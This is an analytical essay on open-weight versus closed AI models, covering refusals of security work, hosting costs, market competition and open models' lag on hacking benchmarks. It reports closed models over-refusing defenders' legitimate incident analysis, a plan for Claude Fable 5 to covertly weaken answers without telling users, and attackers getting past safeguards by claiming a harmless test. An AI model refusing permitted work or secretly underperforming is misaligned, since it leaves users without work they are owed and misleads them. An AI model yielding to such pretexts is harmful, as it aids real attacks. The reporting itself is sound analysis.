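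It is hard to tell how much the open model contributed to these changes. Hugging Face passed its complaints to the developers, and its switch to a Chinese model got a lot of attention in Washington. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had been complaining about high refusal rates anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing for the same customers. Both developers can still refuse requests, but they now base the decision more on who the user is and less on what a single request contains.

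In October a second hacking victim responded to refusals by going back to a closed developer for permission, though it could have downloaded the same open model as Hugging Face. Attackers had broken into OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and stolen some of its customers' access keys. Closed models at first helped OpenCode investigate, then began refusing when the team reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode then obtained access to Daybreak Blue, according to SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, which relays a report by Axios.

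### Memory, machines and hourly cost

To run a model at a useful speed, a user normally has to fit all its weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. The space they take depends on the number of parameters and on the precision with which each one is stored:

memory for the weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model when it appeared, according to The Stack. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five could hold the weights, though companies usually rent or buy these chips in servers of eight. The table assumes a round figure of $6 per accelerator per hour for rental, but prices vary several-fold with the provider and contract length.

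| Bits per parameter | Memory for K3's weights | Fewest B300s | Whole servers | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 5 | 1 | $48 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 10 | 2 | $96 |
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 20 | 3 | $144 |

Moonshot published an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with most of its weights at 4 bits. If Moonshot does the same with K3, the first row of the table applies. The real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests because developers keep some parts of a model at higher precision. K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters and takes up roughly 594 gigabytes, or 4.75 bits per parameter. At that rate K3 would need about 1.66 terabytes, or six accelerators. A server with eight would have some 640 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on, which long documents and many simultaneous users can fill quickly.

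Most very large open models use only a small share of their parameters for each word. K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion of its trillion. This reduces the calculation needed, but not the memory, because the next word may require any of the other parameters.

Users who don't have enough memory can reduce the precision of the model's weights themselves or download a version that someone else has compressed. According to noze, Hugging Face ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had published in its own 4-bit format. GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, has 744 billion parameters. If GLM-5.2 is the same size, its weights take about 372 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on two B300s. A commenter on Hugging Face's report said that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers would be enough. That is plausible, because together they have 512 gigabytes of memory, but they would produce text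 much more slowly than a server.

Another reader asked whether smaller companies could manage with Qwen 3.6 27B. At 4 bits, its weights take only 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card, but the model may not be able to decipher an intruder's encrypted code. The lags in the previous section are for the best open models, so anyone who chooses a model to fit their hardware may end up much further behind the frontier.

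On these assumptions, renting a server is cheap for a single emergency, at $1,152 a day, but expensive as a permanent arrangement, at about $420,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it. If the server can produce 18 million tokens an hour when fully busy, the cost is about $2.70 per million tokens. If the company has only enough work to keep it 5 percent busy, the cost rises to about $53 per million. A hosting provider can spread the cost of a server over many customers, so a company with light or irregular use will usually do better to buy access from one than to run the model itself.

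### People, testing, security and licences

Someone has to install the model, keep it running and fix it when it fails. Free software such as vLLM handles much of the work of serving a model to users, but a company still needs people who understand accelerators, networks and the model's quirks. Bianco, who works for Cisco's security research group, Talos, considers in-house frontier-class models unrealistic for most security teams because of the computing, talent and research costs. He has seen many such teams but offers no figures.

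Staff can easily cost more than the hardware. Two engineers at an assumed $250,000 a year each cost $500,000, compared with $420,000 for the rented server. Two people also couldn't watch the server around the clock, because keeping one person on shift for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 full-time employees. Most companies would settle for having someone on call, and a company that already runs its own servers can spend less by adding the model to its existing staff's duties.

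How much work it takes to adapt software to a new model depends on how much the company has built around the old one. Programs like vLLM accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so engineers may be able to connect an application by changing an address and a model name. Getting results of the same quality takes longer. The company may have spent months tuning its instructions to suit one model, and a different model may follow them incorrectly, format its answers differently or use software tools less reliably. The company can only find out by testing the new model on its own tasks. A bank that has built a closed model into its customer service has much more to test than Hugging Face, which needed an analysis of one set of logs and could check the results against other records.

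For some users, confidentiality is reason enough to do all this. During Hugging Face's analysis, the intruder's data and the stolen credentials never left the company's own systems. *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Crowdfense, which deals in undiscovered software flaws, searches for them on local machines for the same reason. Such a flaw can be worth millions of dollars before anyone else learns of it. Crowdfense still uses closed models to reverse-engineer other people's programs, so not every move to an open model is a response to a refusal.

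Running a model in-house brings its own security problems. The attack on Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that made the company's servers run the intruder's code, and files from a model repository can also run malicious code if a user loads them carelessly. A model that reads hostile material may also follow instructions hidden in it. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow such malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. That result is a year old and may not apply to GLM-5.2, but a team that feeds attack logs to a model has good reason to keep it away from passwords and live systems.

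The licence is often the easiest part. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, as ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* notes. This licence allows commercial use and modification as long as the copyright notice stays in place. Other licences have conditions that matter little to an ordinary company or a security team. Meta's licences for Llama require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Meta can refuse. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. A company's own rules, or its customers', may be a bigger obstacle if they exclude Chinese models.

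Many of these costs shrink if the user prepares in advance. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies to set up a self-hosted model for incident response ahead of time, so that they don't have to improvise during a break-in as Hugging Face did. Suppose the preparation costs *C* a year, the chance of being refused in an emergency is *p* a year, and such a refusal would cost the company *H*. Preparing pays if

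*p* × *H* > *C*

If choosing and testing an open model and arranging to rent a server on demand costs $50,000 a year, and the chance of needing them is 10 percent each year, preparing is worthwhile only if a refusal would cost more than $500,000. A large online platform could lose that much in hours. A small firm would probably lose less, so it may sensibly stay unprepared and have to accept a closed developer's decision.

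### Hosting providers as gatekeepers

A user without suitable hardware can buy access to an open-weight model from a hosting provider. This removes most of the work described above, but the user then needs the host's consent. Amazon Bedrock, for example, applies Amazon's acceptable use policy to both the open-weight and closed models it offers, and screens for abuse automatically. A host can add filters that the model's developer never intended, close an account or decline to carry a model. It also receives the user's data, so Hugging Face would have lost the confidentiality it valued if it had sent its logs to an outside host.

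The sites that distribute weights have similar powers. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive internet forum. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models designed to depict real people, citing pressure from payment companies among its reasons. Anyone who had not already downloaded the files then had to find them elsewhere.

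Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia already dominates the market for accelerators, and it published the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used in July. The purchase also gives Nvidia control over the main place where people get open models. The company has little obvious reason to restrict them, since people who download large models need chips to run them. But it might favour models and formats that work best on its own hardware, and a government that wanted to restrict some models would have one large American company to pressure.

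In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West grant that openness can bring transparency and let people reuse and extend a model, but argue that it does little by itself to spread power. Building and running large AI systems also takes data, labour, development software and computing power, which a few companies control. For example, the most popular software for building models came from Meta and Google, and most developers write for Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's own programming system, CUDA. Companies that publish models can also strengthen their position, because outsiders then improve the companies' technology for free and build on their standards.

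The argument is strongest for training new models. A refused user doesn't have to train one and, on the figures above, can rent enough computing power to run even Kimi K3 for $48 an hour. Concentration among chip makers also doesn't directly give them control over how people use the chips, since Nvidia, unlike a closed developer, normally doesn't see what its customers ask their models to do.

Another reply to Widder and colleagues is that hosts compete. Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model if the licence allows it, so a customer who loses access to one host can use the same model on another, with much less retesting than a different model would require. To block a use completely, someone would have to persuade every host to refuse it, including small and foreign hosts.

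How much protection this gives depends on whether the hosts decide independently. Suppose there are *n* hosts, each of which would refuse a customer with probability *q*, and a probability *c* that some common cause, such as a government order, makes them all refuse at once. The chance that the customer finds no host is

P(no host) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *qⁿ*

If there is a 5 percent chance that a common cause makes every host refuse, and each host otherwise refuses independently with a probability of 80 percent, a customer has about a 15 percent chance of finding no host among 10. With 30 hosts, the chance falls to just over 5 percent, and adding more can't push it below 5 percent. Competition therefore protects a customer much better against one company's policy than against anything that affects all hosts, such as export controls, payment companies' rules or a shortage of chips. Users with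 their own hardware and a copy of the weights avoid most of these risks until they need new chips or a newer model.

### Refusals built into open models

Open-weight models also refuse requests, because their developers train them to. OpenAI's GPT-OSS declines many of the same requests as OpenAI's closed models. Chinese models also refuse some political questions. China's rules for public AI services, in force since 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and users of DeepSeek's R1 soon found that it avoided or refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Some of this behavior came from filters on DeepSeek's own service, but some was in the weights and so remained in downloaded copies. Political training can also affect the answers a model does give. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives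 more often than American models did, and users may not notice a slanted answer as easily as a refusal.

A second model helps a refused user only if it refuses different things. Opus and Fable blocked requests to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, but GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, analysed them. A historian of modern China might instead find an American closed model more useful. A user with access to both is left without help only on requests that both refuse.

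Users can remove a model's trained refusals once its weights are public. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 altered to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. A user who downloads such a version has to trust whoever altered it and test whether the changes damaged anything else.

Skills that a developer left out are harder to restore. The downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot trained without cybersecurity data, may be poor at analysing an attack even if it doesn't refuse. Users could train it further, but they would need suitable data, more computing power and people who know how to do it. A security team that wants an open model for emergencies may therefore do better with an older or generally weaker one that has the relevant skills.

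## Whether open models discipline closed developers in the market

When a refused customer moves to an open model, as Hugging Face did to analyse a break-in on its systems, the closed developer loses a sale. If enough customers can do the same, the developer has a commercial reason to refuse less often. Customers can also leave over price, and nearly all the available data concern prices and usage. These data are only indirect evidence about refusals, because a developer can cut its prices to keep ordinary customers and still refuse the few it doesn't want.

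### Contestable markets and competitive fringes

In a contestable market, even a company with no competitors charges little more than its costs, because a newcomer would otherwise undercut it. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the theory in a 1982 book. It assumes that newcomers can win customers before the incumbent cuts its price, and can leave without losing their investment. Airlines were an early example because they can move planes between routes, but later studies found that fares still depended on how many airlines actually flew a route.

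Selling access to an existing open-weight model comes close to meeting these conditions. A hosting provider can download the weights, rent accelerators by the hour and stop renting if too few customers come. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that the cost of renting accelerators therefore limited what anyone could charge for access to R1. Training a new frontier model is much riskier because it costs billions of dollars that the developer can't recover if the model fails to sell, and incumbents can change their prices the day it launches. The threat of entry should therefore hold down prices for threshold uses that an open model already handles, but have much less effect on prices at the frontier.

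A second economic model describes a dominant firm that faces a competitive fringe. The dominant firm sets the price, and many small firms sell as much as they profitably can at that price. Suppose that all the closed developers together are the dominant firm and the companies hosting open models are the fringe. The closed developers then sell whatever the fringe leaves:

closed sales = market demand − fringe supply

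If the closed developers raise their price by 1 percent, they lose sales in two ways. Some customers use less AI, and others buy from the fringe, which expands because the higher price makes expansion profitable. The percentage of sales they lose is their demand elasticity:

ε_D = (ε_M + s_F × η_F) / s_D

Here ε_M is the elasticity of demand in the whole market, η_F is the percentage by which the fringe expands when the price rises by 1 percent, and s_F and s_D are the market shares of the fringe and the dominant firm. The formula divides by s_D because the dominant firm bears the whole loss. If it has 80 percent of the market, losing sales equal to 1 percent of the market means losing 1.25 percent of its own sales.

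Profit is highest when the margin, the fraction of the price above the cost of serving one more request, is 1/ε_D. The table is based on an assumed dominant share of 0.8 and market elasticity of 1.

| Fringe supply elasticity | Dominant firm's demand elasticity | Margin | Price if serving costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 80% | $5.00 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 57% | $2.33 |
| 6 | 2.75 | 36% | $1.57 |

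A fringe with only a fifth of the market can thus lower the price by a third, from $2.33 to $1.57, if it becomes able to expand more quickly. In practice it would also gain market share, which would lower the margin further. How quickly it can expand depends on the supply of accelerators. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after it launched Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its capacity. Other hosts can share the load once the weights are public, but they need the same scarce chips.

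The biggest omission in this model is quality. It treats tokens from open and closed models as identical, but a closed developer can charge more for better answers. Suppose a programming task takes a million output tokens, which at list prices in July 2026 cost $50 with Claude Fable 5 and $15 with K3. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, Fable is worth the extra $35 if it saves more than 21 minutes of the programmer's work. If it saves more than half an hour, Fable would be the better buy even if K3 were free.

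The model also leaves out switching costs and treats closed developers as one firm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI compete with one another, so their margins could be thin even if there were no open-weight models.

Neither model fits refusals well, and lower prices may even make refusing cheaper. If a customer pays $2.33 for a service that costs $1 to provide, the developer gives up $1.33 by refusing. At a price of $1.57, it gives up only 57 cents. Cheap open models make a refusal less harmful to the customer, but they also reduce the profit the developer loses by refusing. The developer's main worry is then that other customers may leave because they fear being refused next.

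### Tokens, requests and revenue

Much of the public data on usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models through one connection. Taboga used its data to estimate the share held by the closed models of four American developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four developers' closed models | Everything else | The four developers' share |
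|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, use of the four developers' closed models nearly tripled, while use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold. Those other models include some closed ones from other companies, but most of the growth probably came from open ones. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

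Open models also did well when counted by requests. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the company with the most weekly requests. Each call to a model counts as one request regardless of its length, so requests measure how often customers choose a model, while tokens measure how much text they put through it.

Neither count measures revenue. In mid-2025, a token from a closed model cost on average about eight times as much as one from an open model. If that ratio still held in July 2026, the four developers' 23 percent of tokens would have accounted for about 70 percent of spending. The ratio has probably fallen since, because K3 costs far more than earlier open models and DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August.

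OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to switch models, since they chose a service that makes switching easy. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, under contracts that OpenRouter's figures don't cover. Total usage on the platform grew nearly eightfold in those six months, so the falling share of closed models may reflect the arrival of new customers more than switching by existing ones.

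Demirer and co-authors (2025) studied how usage responds to price in one such marketplace. According to Björkegren's summary in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and capabilities. This is some of the better evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes at all. It is harder to say how much of the movement came from price alone, because a new model release usually changes both price and capability.

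Surveys reach people who don't use OpenRouter. The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026 (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Of those who used AI models, half used both open and closed ones, 29 percent used only open ones, and 21 percent used only closed ones. Developers who use both could presumably move some work between them at short notice.

However, open models reached production (use in a finished product or service) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Larger companies were better than small ones at getting closed models into production, but no better with open models. Asked about the difficulties of using open models, only 17 percent of developers said the models weren't good enough. More named the cost of infrastructure (27 percent), security and compliance (26 percent) or maintenance (24 percent), and a user refused by a closed model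 faces the same difficulties in switching to an open one. The survey is weak evidence about businesses as a whole, because a developer who tries a small model on a laptop counts as much as one who runs a bank's customer service.

### Why customers pay the premium

Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated that moving suitable work from closed to open models would save the world economy $24.8 billion a year. In OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80 percent of tokens, even though open models reached some 90 percent of their performance. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. At comparable quality, closed models cost nearly six times as much, according to Business Standard (2026), and open models earned only about 4 percent of the revenue.

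Some of that money is probably wasted through habit or ignorance. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. But an estimate of waste based on benchmark scores also includes money spent on things the benchmarks don't measure. Open models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones. Taboga adds that customers usually pay for a whole service, including software tools, guaranteed availability and a company they can hold liable if something goes wrong, none of which comes with the weights alone.

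He compares the situation with the spread of free software in the 1990s, when many closed software companies feared losing their profits. Most of the money moved to support, infrastructure and products built around the free code, although companies that sold only what had become free suffered. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because open-weight models come from companies that spend heavily on training and may stop publishing them.

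In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects a much worse outcome for closed developers. He argues that open models have reached frontier performance and that large models have become a commodity, so uniform that buyers care only about price. Much of his case rests on DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and Taboga notes that later analyses questioned DeepSeek's claims.

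Closed developers' prices in 2026 don't look like commodity prices. In March, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). By July it was charging twice as much for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic kept the price of its Opus models at $5 and $25, and introduced Fable 5 above them at $10 and $50. The newer models can do more per token, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean a higher margin. But a developer losing customers to cheaper models would find it hard to double its price.

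Prices per token can also mislead because some models write much more than others to reach an answer. K3 wrote about 130 million tokens in the Artificial Analysis test suite, against a median of 63 million for other models. Taboga therefore compares what it cost to run the whole suite:

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
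| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

K3 cost 29 percent less than Sol, a small saving for a company that would have to retest its software. K3 was also about half as fast. The cheapest model in the comparison, xAI's Grok 4.5, was closed. If OpenAI had cut its prices that month, nobody could have told from the price list whether it was responding to Moonshot, Z.ai or xAI.

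Older levels of capability have become far cheaper. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, halving roughly every eight months. Better chips and software explain some of the fall. The theory of contestable markets would predict the rest for threshold uses, where any company with accelerators can enter.

Closed developers' revenue has probably grown quickly too. The four American developers sold nearly three times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January, at list prices that mostly held or rose, although customers may have shifted towards each developer's cheaper models. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. That is more than four times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which was about $300 million in June. Some of the money may come from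 investors, but the spending gives an idea of the demand Anthropic expects.

### What investors expected

Share prices are another place to look for signs of competition, because investors should mark down companies that they expect to lose business. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January 2025, when investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1. Many investors apparently concluded that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent over the same period. It fell by the same amount between 15 and 17 July 2026, when Moonshot released K3, but Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6 percent.

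The biggest losers in July were two other Chinese developers of open models, Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI), which fell 35.1 percent, and MiniMax, which fell 17.1 percent. Futures contracts linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet listed their shares, fell 5 percent and 1.8 percent respectively. Alibaba, which has large businesses besides its Qwen models, fell 0.7 percent. Investors seem to have expected K3 to take more business from companies that sold little besides a similar model than from the American closed developers.

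Taboga calls these raw price changes descriptive, not causal. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July investors were also reassessing chip shares and reacting to a renewed US–Iran war. The futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly in small volumes. But general bad news would be unlikely to cut Z.ai's value by a third and barely affect Alibaba's.

Björkegren looked at more releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and 2025. He compared long-term American bond yields over the 15 trading days before and after each release, using a statistical method that allows for overlapping periods. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around an open one. Investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people, or companies to borrow more to use them. The release dates may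 also have coincided with other news. Share prices would be more informative about competition. Those of American technology companies tied to AI may have done worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy to be sure.

### Cursor's alternatives

A good test of whether refusals lose customers would be to track where a large buyer's users went after a developer cut the buyer off. OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor might have provided such a test, but OpenAI dropped the plan in December. The dispute still shows what alternatives Cursor had and how many of them depended on open weights.

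SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. OpenAI gave notice two weeks later, explaining that the contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI may therefore have given notice partly to preserve its option to cancel while it negotiated safeguards. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, which fits that reading but also fits its own explanation that it wanted to spare developers.

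OpenAI probably had only modest revenue at stake. Cursor's revenue was running at roughly $4 billion a year, according to AI Central. If Cursor had paid all of it to model suppliers in proportion to traffic, OpenAI's 5 percent share would have been $200 million a year. The amount at stake was probably less, since Cursor had other costs and some users would have kept paying OpenAI directly. But traffic is only a rough guide to spending, because expensive models cost more per request.

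Cursor did have a substitute built on open weights. In March 2026 it had released Composer 2, a coding model based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* says that Cursor trained K2.5 further, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on practice tasks that closely imitated work inside Cursor. Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Cursor says that it used the same K2.5 base, and that 85 percent of the computing power used to make the model went into the additional training.

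Composer performed well enough to be a serious alternative for many coding tasks. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. A company's own test tends to favor its product, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. The standard version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Opus.

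It is unclear how much Composer affected OpenAI's decision. The 5 percent figure for OpenAI doesn't show how the remaining traffic was divided among Composer, Claude and other models. Anthropic was keen to keep supplying Claude, and Cursor's new owner had its own closed model, Grok. With Claude, Gemini and Grok available, OpenAI would have faced much the same loss of business even without Composer.

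IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggests that Anthropic's desire for access to SpaceX's computing power gave it a reason to keep supplying Cursor. IDC also notes that OpenAI's withdrawal would have helped Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. TechCrunch speculates that SpaceX's hope of winning OpenAI as a data-centre customer may have contributed to the later agreement. These explanations are speculative, but they concern bargaining between large closed developers, and open models play little part in them.

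Open weights probably mattered more at an earlier stage. In early 2026 Cursor was buying models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding tools, so it needed a product that its suppliers couldn't take away. Starting from K2.5 saved it the cost of training a large model from scratch. Moonshot said in a statement that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting provider Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

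Composer is closed, so Cursor's customers depend on Cursor for access to it. Open weights gave them one more supplier, which can also refuse them. Cursor may also not need Moonshot's models for long. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total computing power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the two companies already planned to release a jointly trained model. After Cursor's tool was renamed Grok Build, its terminal version offered models from Anthropic and Google and some open-weight ones, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

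### Anthropic's hidden restriction

In June 2026 Anthropic partly backed down within about a day over the policy that Konwinski criticised. It ended the secrecy but kept the restriction.

The policy came with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. In the system card, a long document about the model's safety, Anthropic said that Fable would limit its effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". The examples in the passage, which Willison quotes, are the systems that prepare and run the first stage of training, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic already had a contractual ban on developing competing models, but it argued that without a technical restriction as well, the people most willing to break the ban would benefit most.

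Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. When Fable blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, it told the user and switched to a weaker model. For requests about frontier AI development, it would have deliberately weakened its answer without telling the user. After the protests, Anthropic apologised and promised to make these safeguards visible too. It also warned that it might block harmless requests more often while it refined the filters.

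The protests came from influential people in the field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, also objected. The dispute came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing about a week earlier.

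Goldman reports no customers who cancelled or moved to an open model, but a day would have been too short to see many. Nathan Lambert, one of the angriest critics, works on open models himself, yet he complained about losing access to "the cutting edge models for my work". He would have had much less reason to complain if an open model could have done the same work.

Fear of losing customers may still have influenced Anthropic. The blocked requests brought in very little revenue, but the secrecy affected everyone who used Fable, because a customer who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or been restricted. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers worried about paying for a model that didn't do what they expected. If customers who brought in 1 percent of Fable's revenue had left over this, Anthropic would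 have lost about 33 times as much as by refusing 0.03 percent of requests at average prices. Those customers could have gone to OpenAI or Google as easily as to an open model.

Secrecy also makes it harder for competition to limit a refusal, because a user who gets a subtly worse answer may not know to try another model. A user who sees that Fable has declined a request can try it on K3 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gave affected users that option by making the restriction visible, although an open model that trails Fable is a poor substitute for people trying to build something better than Fable.

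Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable because of Anthropic's data retention terms, according to a report in The Verge cited by The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic stores users' prompts and Fable's answers for up to 30 days to run its safety filters, and for up to two years if it finds signs of a violation. Microsoft did not restrict Anthropic's other models, which did not have this retention requirement. The nearest substitute for Fable for Microsoft's staff was another Claude model.

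## Dangerous uses: how long a closed developer's restriction holds

Closed developers refuse some requests because they fear the user would cause harm with the answer, for example by breaking into a hospital's network. Lost revenue matters little in these cases. For a threshold use, which requires only a certain level of capability, refusing can prevent the harm only until an open-weight model reaches that level.

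A restriction of this kind buys time, and the time is worth more if defenders use it well. Suppose a new closed model can find flaws in widely used software, and its developer gives it only to people who will fix them. Open models catch up *L* months later. Defenders fix a share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, and attackers with such a model do harm in proportion to the flaws that remain. Without the restriction, attackers start at once, with every flaw still open. With it, they start *L* months later, when only (1 − *r*)^*L* of the flaws are left, and the harm shrinks in the same proportion:

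share of harm prevented = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*L*

| Share of flaws fixed each month | Open models four months behind | Open models seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 20% | 59% | 79% |

If nobody fixes the flaws, the same attacks happen later. Four months of fast repair prevent more harm than seven months of slow repair. The repair rates are invented, and the formula leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding.

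### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) used the idea to judge open models, but it applies equally to a closed developer deciding whether to refuse a request. If an attacker can get the same help from a downloaded model, refusing doesn't prevent the harm. The refusal may still hurt defenders who can't switch to an open model as easily as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to analyse its attack logs.

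But open models don't always give attackers the same help as closed ones. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) relays a report that hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. They used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI (formerly SpaceXAI), and got round some safeguards by telling the models that they were being tested in harmless environments. The closed models probably added something, if only convenience, because the hackers would have had little reason to use them if Moonshot's open models had worked equally well.

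A closed developer can also monitor how people use its models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how, in September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no AI company would have seen the campaign. Refusing a suspicious user can therefore make misuse harder to detect, if the user switches to a model that nobody monitors.

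Judging each release by its marginal risk also has a weakness when a whole industry does it, because small increases can add up. Each developer can truthfully say that its new model adds little to what the last one made possible, but after ten such releases attacks may have become far easier.

### How far behind open models are on hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, on which Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The seven-month estimate comes from longer simulated attacks, where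 GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI puts less weight on the longer attacks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, likewise judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. One test, ExploitBench, requires a model to find a working way to exploit each of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about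 20 hours. The table combines the results of UK AISI and CAISI (2026) with the closed models' average score from The Decoder.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full attacks in ten attempts | none reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |

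Kimi K3's single success was the first reported completion of the network attack by an open model. The first closed model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, and promised the weights by 27 July, 111 days after it.

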